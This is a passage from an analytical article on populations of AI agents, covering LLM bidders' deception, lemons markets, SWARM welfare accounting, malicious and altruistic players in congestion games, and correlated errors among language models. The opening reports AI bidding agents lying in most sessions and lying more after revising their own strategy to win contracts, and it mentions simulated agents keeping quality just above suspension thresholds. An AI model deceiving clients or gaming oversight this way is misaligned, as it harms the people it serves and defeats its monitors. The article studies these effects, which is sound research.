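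With instructions that did not mention deception, bidders running on six models told at least one lie in 84% to 94% of sessions. After one bidder reviewed a session and rewrote its own strategy, it lied in 90% to 98% of sessions. Competition could hardly raise the share of deceivers further, because nearly all the bidders lied from the start. However, the share of messages in a session that contained a lie rose from 36–64% to 48–78%, depending on the model, and the share of contracts won rose from 2–10% to 20–48%.

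The bidders may also have learned to present their offers better, so the extra contracts they won were not necessarily due to lying more. In a smaller test that allowed deception, agents advised to compete honestly also had high win rates, and Gemini won every contract. But these agents still lied in about 40% of their messages, so the test doesn't show how a truthful bidder would have done.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a few honest newcomers couldn't take over a population of deceivers. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because only one bidder revised its strategy, it did so only once, and no population of bidders competed over time. The bidders also faced little penalty for being caught, since no later client could see their record.

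### When the share of dishonest agents can change

When agents or their users copy whichever strategy earns the most, cooperators spread if their share starts above the threshold and die out if it starts below. With the 5.9% threshold for tit-for-tat players, for example, a 10% share would grow and a 3% share would disappear. In the large anonymous groups that Willis and colleagues studied, collective agents ended up at about the share that random switching could maintain, and no higher share sustained itself. Starting with more of them would probably only delay the decline. Gossip is more promising because it can make defectors earn less than cooperators, though Zhu and colleagues did not let agents copy each other's strategies.

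The amount of deception changed faster in the mixed groups and the trading teams than it does through copying. It changed as soon as the same models worked with different agents or had different roles, without anyone revising an instruction. A developer who tests each agent alone and counts the honest ones may therefore get a number that no longer holds once the agents work together.

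## Can a partly dishonest population do better than an honest one?

Dishonest members usually make a group worse off, sometimes abruptly. The economist George Akerlof gave the classic example in a 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", an American term for bad used cars. In such a market, buyers cannot tell honest sellers' goods from those of dishonest sellers.

Suppose an honest item is worth 10 to a buyer and costs 6 to supply, while a fake is worth nothing and costs nothing. If a share h of the items on sale are honest, a buyer will pay at most 10h. Honest sellers need at least 6, so they leave once h falls below 60%. In the table, 100 sellers have one item each, and buyers compete until they pay the full 10h.

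| Honest sellers among 100 | Price | Each honest seller gains | Each dishonest seller gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4 | – | 400 |
| 80 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 320 |
| 60 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 240 |
| 59 | No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first 40 dishonest sellers reduces the total by 4, the value an honest seller would have created. With a forty-first, buyers will pay only 5.90, so the honest sellers leave, only fakes are left, and the remaining 240 is lost. The minimum honest share the market needs is the cost of an honest item divided by its value, so if honest items cost only 2 to supply, the market could survive with 80% fakes. But dishonest sellers earn more than honest ones while the market lasts, so if sellers imitate the highest earners, the honest share will keep falling.

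AI agents may also withdraw from markets with deceptive traders. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that agents running on GPT-4o mini rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades in a simulation of such a market. They consider this consistent with Akerlof's theory but give no figure for the same model among honest traders, so the model may be reluctant to trade even when no one is deceptive.

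### The purity paradox

That test used SWARM, a program for simulating groups of agents with different dispositions. The project's *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems* also reports that populations with only 20% honest agents achieved 55% higher welfare than wholly honest ones, which seems to contradict Akerlof's result. The project calls this the "purity paradox". The honest agents here are mostly scripted programs that do their tasks well.

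The explanation lies in how the simulation calculates welfare. Agents interact in pairs, and each interaction has a probability p of being beneficial. In the basic version, a beneficial interaction gives the pair 2 points between them. A harmful one costs the pair 1 point and also does 2 points of harm to the wider system. The pair's expected surplus S and the expected harm E to others are therefore

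S = 2p − (1 − p)

E = 2(1 − p).

The agent that proposes the interaction and its partner then receive

proposer: θS − τ − c₁ − ρE + wr₁

partner: (1 − θ)S + τ − c₂ − ρE + wr₂.

Here θ is the proposer's share of the surplus, τ is any payment from the proposer to the partner, c₁ and c₂ are taxes and penalties, and wr₁ and wr₂ are bonuses for reputation. The simulation charges each of the two agents a share ρ of the harm to others. Adding the two lines together and leaving out penalties and bonuses gives a total of

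S − 2ρE.

When ρ is 0, the total leaves out harm to others. When ρ is 0.5, half of the harm counts against each agent, so the total includes it once. When ρ is 1, all of the harm counts against each agent, so the total includes it twice.

Suppose an honest population completes 100 interactions with p = 0.8, and a mostly dishonest one completes 250 with p = 0.6. The pairs gain 140 points in the honest population and 200 in the mostly dishonest one, so at ρ = 0 the mostly dishonest population looks 43% better off. But it also does 200 points of harm to others, compared with 40 for the honest population. Subtracting that harm once leaves the honest population with 100 points and the mostly dishonest one with zero.

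These numbers are invented, but the formulas show that something similar must have happened. If both populations had the same number of interactions, the population with the higher p would always have the larger surplus. The less honest populations must therefore have interacted more, unless penalties and reputation bonuses explain their larger surpluses.

Aiersilan and Savitt's figures fit the formula. They ran one population with six values of ρ, including these three.

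| ρ | How often the total counts harm to others | Reported welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | 262 |
| 0.5 | Once | 97 |
| 1 | Twice | −68 |

Each step lowers welfare by 165 points, which must be the total harm to others. The other three values lie on the same straight line. The average quality of interactions stayed the same throughout because the scripted agents did not respond to the charge.

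The agents behaved the same way and did the same harm at every value of ρ, although Aiersilan and Savitt describe the fall from 262 to −68 as a collapse in welfare and conclude that charging agents in full makes the system unsustainable. If the charges are payments that someone else receives, welfare for everyone affected was 97 in all three cases. The charge can have a real effect when agents respond to it. In a companion simulation at ρ = 1, letting the standard for accepting interactions adapt reduced the average expected harmfulness of accepted interactions by 34% and raised welfare by 137%.

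SWARM itself calls the purity paradox a measurement artefact that disappears when ρ is at least 0.5. Honest populations then do better, by a reported 43%. The 20% result shows that agents can gain more among themselves if nobody counts their effects on others, like the sellers in Anthropic's experiment who agreed on minimum prices. It is not evidence that dishonesty benefits a group as a whole.

The same problem affects another of the project's results. The scenario with the highest welfare had eight agents, three of which kept the quality of their work just above the level at which the system would suspend them. Welfare was 44 points per agent, compared with 36 in the basic scenario. Counting harm to others once, and ignoring penalties and bonuses, reduces welfare to roughly 11 points per agent in the eight-agent scenario and 16 in the basic one.

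Even ρ = 0.5 gives the right total only if p is accurate, and a deceptive agent can inflate p. The simulation estimates p from four signals. Progress on the task has a weight of 0.4, while avoiding rework, passing checks and keeping the partner engaged have weights of 0.2 each. An agent that makes no progress but gets full marks on the other three signals receives a p of 0.77, which is higher than the honest agents' average of 0.74. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they did not calibrate these estimates against human judgements.

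### Collapse at half

The SWARM project also reports that populations collapse when too many members are adversarial, meaning they try to do as much harm as possible. Its software documentation places the threshold between 37.5% and 50%, based on 11 scenarios, while its summary page gives 50%.

The range may come from just two scenarios, each with eight agents. With four adversarial agents, all activity eventually stopped, while with three it continued. A group of eight can't have an adversarial share between 37.5% and 50%, so the range's apparent precision reflects the group size.

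The two scenarios also differed in other ways, any of which might explain why one group collapsed and the other did not. In the first, two of the four adversarial agents could behave well for a while after a suspension and then resume their attacks. The second had two opportunists, larger penalties for harm in its payoffs, no random audits and a system for detecting collusion.

The collapse also had a different cause from the one in Akerlof's market, where honest sellers leave because the price is too low. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute the shutdown in the simulation to the safety mechanisms, which suspend agents whose recent interactions look too harmful. Changing the rules can therefore change the outcome without changing the population. In a group of seven with one adversarial agent, welfare was 38 with the strictest suspension rule, 109 with a looser one and 147 with the loosest. The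 strictest rule also left the accepted interactions slightly more harmful on average than the loosest did.

Each published result averages only five runs, and most of the agents follow fixed scripts. The simulations suggest that a group can stop functioning when half its members attack it, but they do not establish a threshold for other agents or rules.

### When a saboteur helps everyone else

Malicious players can sometimes leave everyone else better off, even after counting the harm they cause. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) calls this the "windfall of malice". In the paper's model, ordinary players are selfish, and a malicious player cares only about making the others worse off.

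A prisoner's dilemma for three players who can also "inspect" shows how one malicious player can leave the others better off. Suppose cooperating costs a player 2 and gives each of the other two 4, while defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Inspecting costs the inspector 1, takes 5 from each defector and takes 1 from each cooperator. Three selfish players all defect and earn nothing. If one of them becomes malicious and inspects, each of the others loses 5 by defecting but only 3 by cooperating, so both cooperate and earn 1 each.

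The inspector has the same effect as the people who paid to punish free riders, although it acts out of spite. It helps the others only because it is short-sighted. A malicious player that anticipated their reaction would never inspect, and the others would go back to defecting and earning nothing.

Babaioff and colleagues found the same effect in road traffic. Suppose the main route has a first road, a choice of two middle roads, and a last road. When all drivers take this route, each of the three stages takes 30 minutes, for a total of 90. Two bypasses always take 60 minutes each. One replaces the first and middle stages, and the other replaces the middle and last stages. A driver who takes a bypass still needs 30 minutes for the remaining stage, so nobody gains by switching.

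Now let a saboteur control a tenth of the traffic and send it down every road that can become congested, including both middle roads.

1. The middle stage slows down, so some drivers switch to the bypasses.
2. Each of these drivers avoids either the first road or the last one, which makes those roads faster.
3. The traffic settles when about 7% of it uses the bypasses. The first and last roads then take 29 minutes each and the middle stage takes 31, for a total of 89.

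Everyone saves only a minute because this example assumes that delay on a congestible road rises in proportion to traffic. If delay instead rises with traffic to the power d, replacing a small share of the drivers with malicious ones shortens journeys by a fraction equal to about d/9 times that share. If d is 9 and a tenth of the drivers are malicious, journeys fall from 90 minutes to about 82.

The benefit appears only in comparison with selfish drivers, because the saboteur partly corrects a problem that an honest population would not have. In the proportional version, drivers who cooperated to minimise total delay would send a third of the traffic through the middle and two thirds over the bypasses, and their journeys would average 70 minutes. In the inspection game, three cooperators would earn 6 each.

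Other networks have no windfall, and malicious drivers can do damage far out of proportion to their share of the traffic. Babaioff and colleagues describe a network of parallel routes in which malicious traffic can double back and pass through all of them. With ten routes and delay proportional to traffic, replacing 1% of the drivers with malicious ones makes journeys 9% longer.

A saboteur can also prevent traffic from settling. On two identical roads where delay rises with the square of traffic, ordinary drivers want to spread out, while the saboteur wants to crowd the busier one. If the drivers and the saboteur each control half the traffic, no fixed pattern satisfies both, so the saboteur has to choose its road at random.

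Research on related games has found that malicious players can harm or help the group. Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, studied players who are each malicious with some probability and found that in some games this possibility improves the worst stable outcome. *The Effect of Malice on the Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (2009) considers games where players spread a load, delay rises linearly, and a cooperative planner controls all the traffic that isn't malicious or selfish. It finds that a malicious player can do no more harm in these games than a set of selfish ones.

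### Liars that nobody suspects

In the traffic example, drivers could see which roads were slow. A liar can do much more harm when the effect of the lie is hidden. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) studies a network in which each computer chooses whether to install antivirus software. A virus then infects a random computer and spreads to unprotected neighbours. Malicious computers falsely report having installed the software.

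Suppose 990 computers form a grid with ten columns of 99. A computer loses 1 if it installs protection and 10 if it is infected. If every second column is protected, each unprotected computer is in an exposed group of 99 and has a one in ten chance of infection. Its expected loss is 1, the same as the loss from installing protection, so no selfish computer gains by changing its decision.

Four liars in the protected columns, 0.4% of the population, can join all five exposed columns into one group. Each exposed computer then has about a one in two chance of infection, and the average cost for the other 986 computers triples.

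The result reverses if the computers know that there are four liars and prepare for their worst possible arrangement. More computers then install protection, and the grid can settle with the exposed columns split into groups of 19. The paper calls this the "Fear Factor". Selfish computers normally install too little protection because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours, and fear partly offsets this.

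The table compares these arrangements with a cooperative one that protects one middle column and every fifth row. The liars are placed where they do the most damage, and the figures exclude the liars' own costs.

| Population | Average cost per computer |
|---|---|
| Selfish, no liars | 1.00 |
| Selfish, four liars that nobody suspects | 3.03 |
| Selfish, four liars that everybody fears | 0.69 |
| Selfish, no liars but everybody fears four | 0.61 |
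| Cooperative, no liars | 0.41 |
| Cooperative, four liars | 0.49 |

Computers that expect liars in their population do better when there are none than when there are some, so the benefit comes from the expectation and not from the lying itself. The cooperative population does better still, even with four liars in it.

These figures describe particular stable arrangements, and the same grid has others. Moscibroda and colleagues compare the worst stable outcomes with and without liars, and for the fearful case they prove a lower limit on the damage that does not rule out an improvement. The effect also requires the selfish players to be extremely cautious. Babaioff and colleagues point out that each selfish player in this model acts as if all the attackers were targeting it.

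A designer might try to get the benefit of fear without real attackers. *Fear in Mediation* studies a mediator that suggests an action to each player, who is free to ignore it. In a variant of the game about a crowded bar, such a mediator can improve on the best outcome that selfish players reach by themselves. But the paper proves that no mediator can do this in the congestion games where Babaioff and colleagues found their windfall. Unlike a real saboteur, a mediator can't change how long each road takes, only what drivers expect.

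### How many altruistic drivers does a road need?

One can add altruists, rather than saboteurs, to a selfish population. Altruists here are drivers who choose the slower road to reduce delays for others. The economist Arthur Pigou's example of two roads shows how much they can help.

Both roads lead to the same place. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, 30 if half the drivers do, and so on in proportion. Selfish drivers all take the short road, because it is never slower than the long one, and everyone's journey takes 60 minutes. If a share a of the drivers take the long road for the others' sake, the average journey in minutes is

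60a + 60(1 − a)².

If a is the proportion of drivers who are altruists, the altruists still need 60 minutes, while the selfish drivers now need only 60(1 − a). The average falls to 54.6 minutes with 10% altruists and reaches its minimum of 45 when half the drivers are altruists. The altruists give up the chance to share in this improvement.

Here even a single altruist helps, because no selfish driver wants to take the long road. But if the long road takes only 48 minutes, selfish drivers use the short road until it also takes 48 minutes. This happens when 80% of them are on the short road and 20% are on the long one. If altruists replace some or all of that 20%, the selfish drivers they replace move to the short road and delay stays the same, as with the agents that stayed off a crowded server. Delay falls only when more than 20% of drivers are altruists.

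| Altruistic drivers | Average journey, 60-minute long road | Average journey, 48-minute long road |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 | 48.0 |
| 10% | 54.6 | 48.0 |
| 20% | 50.4 | 48.0 |
| 40% | 45.6 | 40.8 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| 60% | 45.6 | 38.4 |
| 100% | 60.0 | 48.0 |

In 2007, the computer scientists Yogeshwer Sharma and David Williamson studied this kind of threshold, the smallest amount of traffic that must follow a planner's directions before total delay starts to fall. In the two-road example, it equals the share of selfish drivers who would use the long road anyway. A small altruistic minority is therefore most useful where no selfish driver uses the alternative that is better for the group.

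*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) notes that a mixture of altruistic and selfish players can also do significantly worse than a purely selfish population in some settings. It adds that in congestion games with very many small players, welfare is sure to improve if every player gives at least some weight to the welfare of all.

In the last row of the table, a partly selfish population really does better than an entirely altruistic one. If every driver takes the long road for the others' sake, the short road is empty and nobody benefits. Replacing half of these drivers with selfish ones cuts the average journey from 60 minutes to 45. But the altruists could achieve the same average by taking turns on the short road, and each would get the faster journey half the time.

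## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

In the road example, the drivers who took the long road meant well but did badly because they all acted alike. Honest voters can fail in the same way. Suppose seven of the company's ten agents run on the same language model, and that model misreads a clause in supplier B's contract. Seven votes go to the wrong supplier, just as they would if the agents were saboteurs. Catching liars would not help, because every agent has reported what it believes, which is what honesty means in this section.

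The voting threshold for groups with saboteurs assumed honest members make mistakes independently. Developers often try to get that independence by combining models from different companies. This helps somewhat, but the models' mistakes overlap so much that a group has far fewer independent opinions than members.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Error correlation measures whether two models fail on the same questions. Each model gets a list of scores, with a 1 for each question it gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right. The correlation between the two lists is 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 if one model is equally likely to fail whether or not the other does.

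Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both models are wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation is r, the share is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each get 20% of questions wrong would both be wrong on 4% of them if their errors were independent. With an error correlation of 0.5, they would both be wrong on 12%.

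The outcome of a vote also depends on whether the models that fail give the same wrong answer. If two of five voters are right and the other three all choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins. If the three each choose a different wrong answer, the right answer has the most votes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore separately measure how often two models both fail when at least one does, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both fail. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so models that fail together always agree.

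### Counting independent opinions

Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of every pair have correlation r. If each error has variance σ², the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The average of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions,

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

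The formula goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Average correlation r | 3 opinions count as | 9 count as | 30 count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, and the models may have seen some of them in training. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Leaving out the questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence barely changed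 the result. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which would make three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

The 0.77 figure probably overstates how much the models share faults. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the error includes luck. Two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have perfectly correlated errors. But luck can't explain all of the models' error. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, although the users could also follow the news while a question was open.

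The formula assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate and that all the pairwise correlations are about equal. It also describes only how much the average forecast varies, so it leaves out any bias the forecasters share. Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and adding more models with the same bias would not remove it.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that the share of open-ended questions that every model got wrong was 2.5 to 8.3 times what the pairwise correlations implied.

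Testing whether models make different mistakes requires measuring the correlation between their errors, not between their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models' votes were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes, but it calculates this from the variation in the votes. By that method, five models that were always right would count as one because they would always agree.

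*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoids this problem and removes most of the effect of chance. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A second method, which doesn't assume that every pair of models is equally correlated, gave almost the same number.

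The nine judges' majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, it was right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions; if they had voted independently, we would expect fewer than one. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two further sets of questions it beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings, since people often disagreed about the same sentences.

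Different models are still better than copies of one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two estimates from the same model and 0.59 between two from different models. By the formula, 30 estimates from one model count as 1.1 independent estimates, while 30 with the lower correlation count as 1.65.

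### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers once hoped that different human programmers would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs, so one team's mistake should rarely matter. The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students did not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more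 and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 such tests would be expected. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. At the 99% confidence level, Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

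Programs from both universities shared faults, although the students hadn't copied each other. Four students assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, but rounding makes this fail in borderline cases. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. About half of the faults occurred in at least two programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been cleared of ambiguities during earlier use.

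A year before, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why programmers who never communicate can still fail together. Let θ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on a given input. A randomly chosen program fails with a probability equal to the average of θ. Two separately chosen programs both fail with a probability equal to the average of θ², which is

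(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes failures coincide more often than they would if independent, even if no two programmers shared a teacher or textbook.

Correlated errors can make majority voting much less accurate. If eleven honest voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. But suppose half of the questions are easy, and each voter gets them right 95% of the time, while the other half are misleading, and each voter gets them right 45% of the time. Each voter still averages 70%, but the majority is right only 68% of the time. Adding more voters lowers this towards 50%, because a very large group gets every easy question right and every misleading one wrong.

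This example also shows that the effective number doesn't capture what happens when most of the group is wrong on the same question. The error correlation between these voters is 0.30, so the eleven count as 2.8 independent voters. Yet three independent voters would be right 78% of the time, ten percentage points more than the eleven.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a less extreme case, in which an average program fails once in 5,000 runs and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. Getting the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, compared with five if the programs failed independently. Voting still helped a great deal, but much less than engineers would have expected.

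*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

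Majority voting still removed about two thirds of the failures. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. About two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. If the programs had failed independently, at the rates found in the study, a group would have failed roughly 0.3 times on average.

Programs that look different can still fail in the same ways. The students' programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines but still shared faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a later analysis that small changes in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) separately measures how programs written by language models differ in their code and in where they fail.

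### Wrong answers that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models' wrong answers. It uses published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

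These percentages are not correlations, so they can't go into the formula for the effective number. The random baseline is also too low, because it ignores that question writers include wrong answers meant to tempt people. Models that shared only a weakness for the same plausible mistake would still sometimes agree. Shared mistakes affect a group's vote in the same way, though, whatever their cause.

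Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. This may be partly because accurate models fail mainly on the hardest questions and on those where the answer key is wrong. If two models give the same correct answer to a question with a wrong key, they count as sharing an error.

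Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades others. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because answers that matched the grader's mistakes were marked correct. The inflation was greatest for models from the same company as the grader.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the models' mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

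### Fifteen models and Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., October 2026) reports a test in which 15 models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The first four rows of the table follow from the published results, and the last two are calculations for comparison.

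| Method | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 models right | 98.4% |
| Majority of 15 independent voters with average accuracy | about 98% |
| At least one right if all 15 guess at random | 98.7% |

In Manrique and colleagues' study, voting beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points higher than picking a model at random, although they conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. Shared errors did lower the vote's score by about 14 points compared with independent voters. The vote lost to the four strongest models, whose votes counted no more than those of the eleven weaker ones.

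Fifteen models that knew nothing about Colombian law and guessed independently would include at least one right answer slightly more than 98.4% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for their claim that the models collectively know the answer and that voting fails to bring it out. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* also suggests that guessing raises such figures. On a set of graduate-level science questions, there were almost none that every model got wrong when the questions were multiple-choice, but there were some when the models had to write their own answers.

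A few questions were also unfair to every model. Some depended on a document the models were not given, or on a court ruling more recent than their training data. Choosing different models would not prevent failures on such questions, because the models all lack the same information.

### Evidence that models differ

Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) read similar data more hopefully in *The ORCA Benchmark*, suggesting that combining models could make results more reliable. They gave five models 500 everyday calculations, such as the balance of a savings account after 18 months. The models answered 45% to 63% correctly, and the correlations between their records of right and wrong answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The models' mistakes only partly overlapped, which the researchers call partial complementarity.

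By the formula, five models with correlations in that range are equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.0 independent models. This is no better than Kohli's panel, where correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the two studies differ more in interpretation than in results.

The models made different kinds of calculation mistakes, with some more prone to rounding errors and others to choosing the wrong formula. Two models that make different mistakes usually arrive at different numbers, so the right number can win with only two votes out of five. This gives voting an advantage on calculations over legal questions with one tempting wrong option, where the wrong votes go to the same answer. Herambourg and colleagues did not run a vote, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

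Tieman and Markou asked whether a developer can pick models that fail differently without testing them on the task first. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. If two responses have similar patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. The distance between responses x and y is

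[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y),

where C is the compressed size and xy is the two texts joined together. The distance is close to 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for texts with nothing in common.

Some of this distance only reflects the length of the responses and which characters they contain. To remove that part, the researchers scrambled the order of the characters in every response, measured the distances again, and subtracted the distances predicted from the scrambled texts. The remainder reflects how each model orders and structures its text.

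On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often. The average correlation was −0.22 after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. It weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 with two better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning alone predicted little or nothing about how often models gave the same wrong answer.

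The researchers then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and took the 200 most diverse. They compared these with other groups of similar accuracy, counting an answer only if at least three members gave it.

| Result per 100 questions | Most diverse groups | Groups of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Choosing models for diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten. This benefit is small compared with the differences in accuracy between models, which spanned 33 points in the law test. Tieman and Markou suggest that there was little diversity to exploit, since even models from 20 providers produced rather similar text. The models they tested answered fixed questions separately. Agents that talk to each other before voting may lose some of their differences.

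### When another model helps

A new member can improve a group by being more accurate or by making different mistakes, and developers often have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Gorbett and colleagues measured both effects in pairs of models that checked the same statements. They used 15 openly available models from five families, and used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity.

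Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

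This follows from the formula for joint errors. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of false statements. If its partner is equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of false statements pass both checks. An equally accurate partner from another model family, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces this to 3.3%. But if the new partner accepts 15% of false statements, the advantage disappears, and if it accepts 20%, 5.1% pass both checks, more than with the original partner.

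A similar limit applies to forecasters. Suppose neither of two forecasters has a bias, and the second one's errors are typically k times as large as the first one's. Averaging them equally beats the first forecaster alone only if

k < √(3 + r²) − r.

If the average gives each forecaster the best possible weight, the second one helps as long as k is less than 1/r.

| Error correlation | Second forecaster's errors can be larger by, with equal weights | With the best weights |
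|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | Any amount |
| 0.2 | 54% | 400% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 150% |
| 0.77 | 13% | 30% |

A much weaker forecaster is therefore worth adding if its errors are nearly independent of the first forecaster's. At the correlation Spiro measured, the second forecaster has to be almost as good as the first to be worth adding. Finding the best weights also requires a record of past forecasts, so equal weights may be safer when there are few past results.

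Weak models do more harm in a vote, because their votes usually count as much as those of strong models. In the law test, the best model was right 90.5% of the time. Two equally accurate partners would each have to be right about 76% of the time for a majority vote of the three to beat the best model alone, even if all their errors were independent. Only five of the other 14 models were that accurate. Shared errors would usually raise the requirement. If nobody knows which model is best, however, voting is still reasonable, because it avoids the risk of relying on one of the worst.

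These calculations need questions with known answers, which a developer may not have. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute. They give both models a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. When the models answered in words, this check detected between 30% and 78% of their shared errors, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. It misses every case in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

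## Does a more varied population resist collective failure?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes even when they answer questions separately. In a group, agents also react to one another, so they can spread a mistake or correct it. Adding different models to a group usually changes both how much the members differ and how good they are, and few experiments separate the two.

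### Copies that make the same choice

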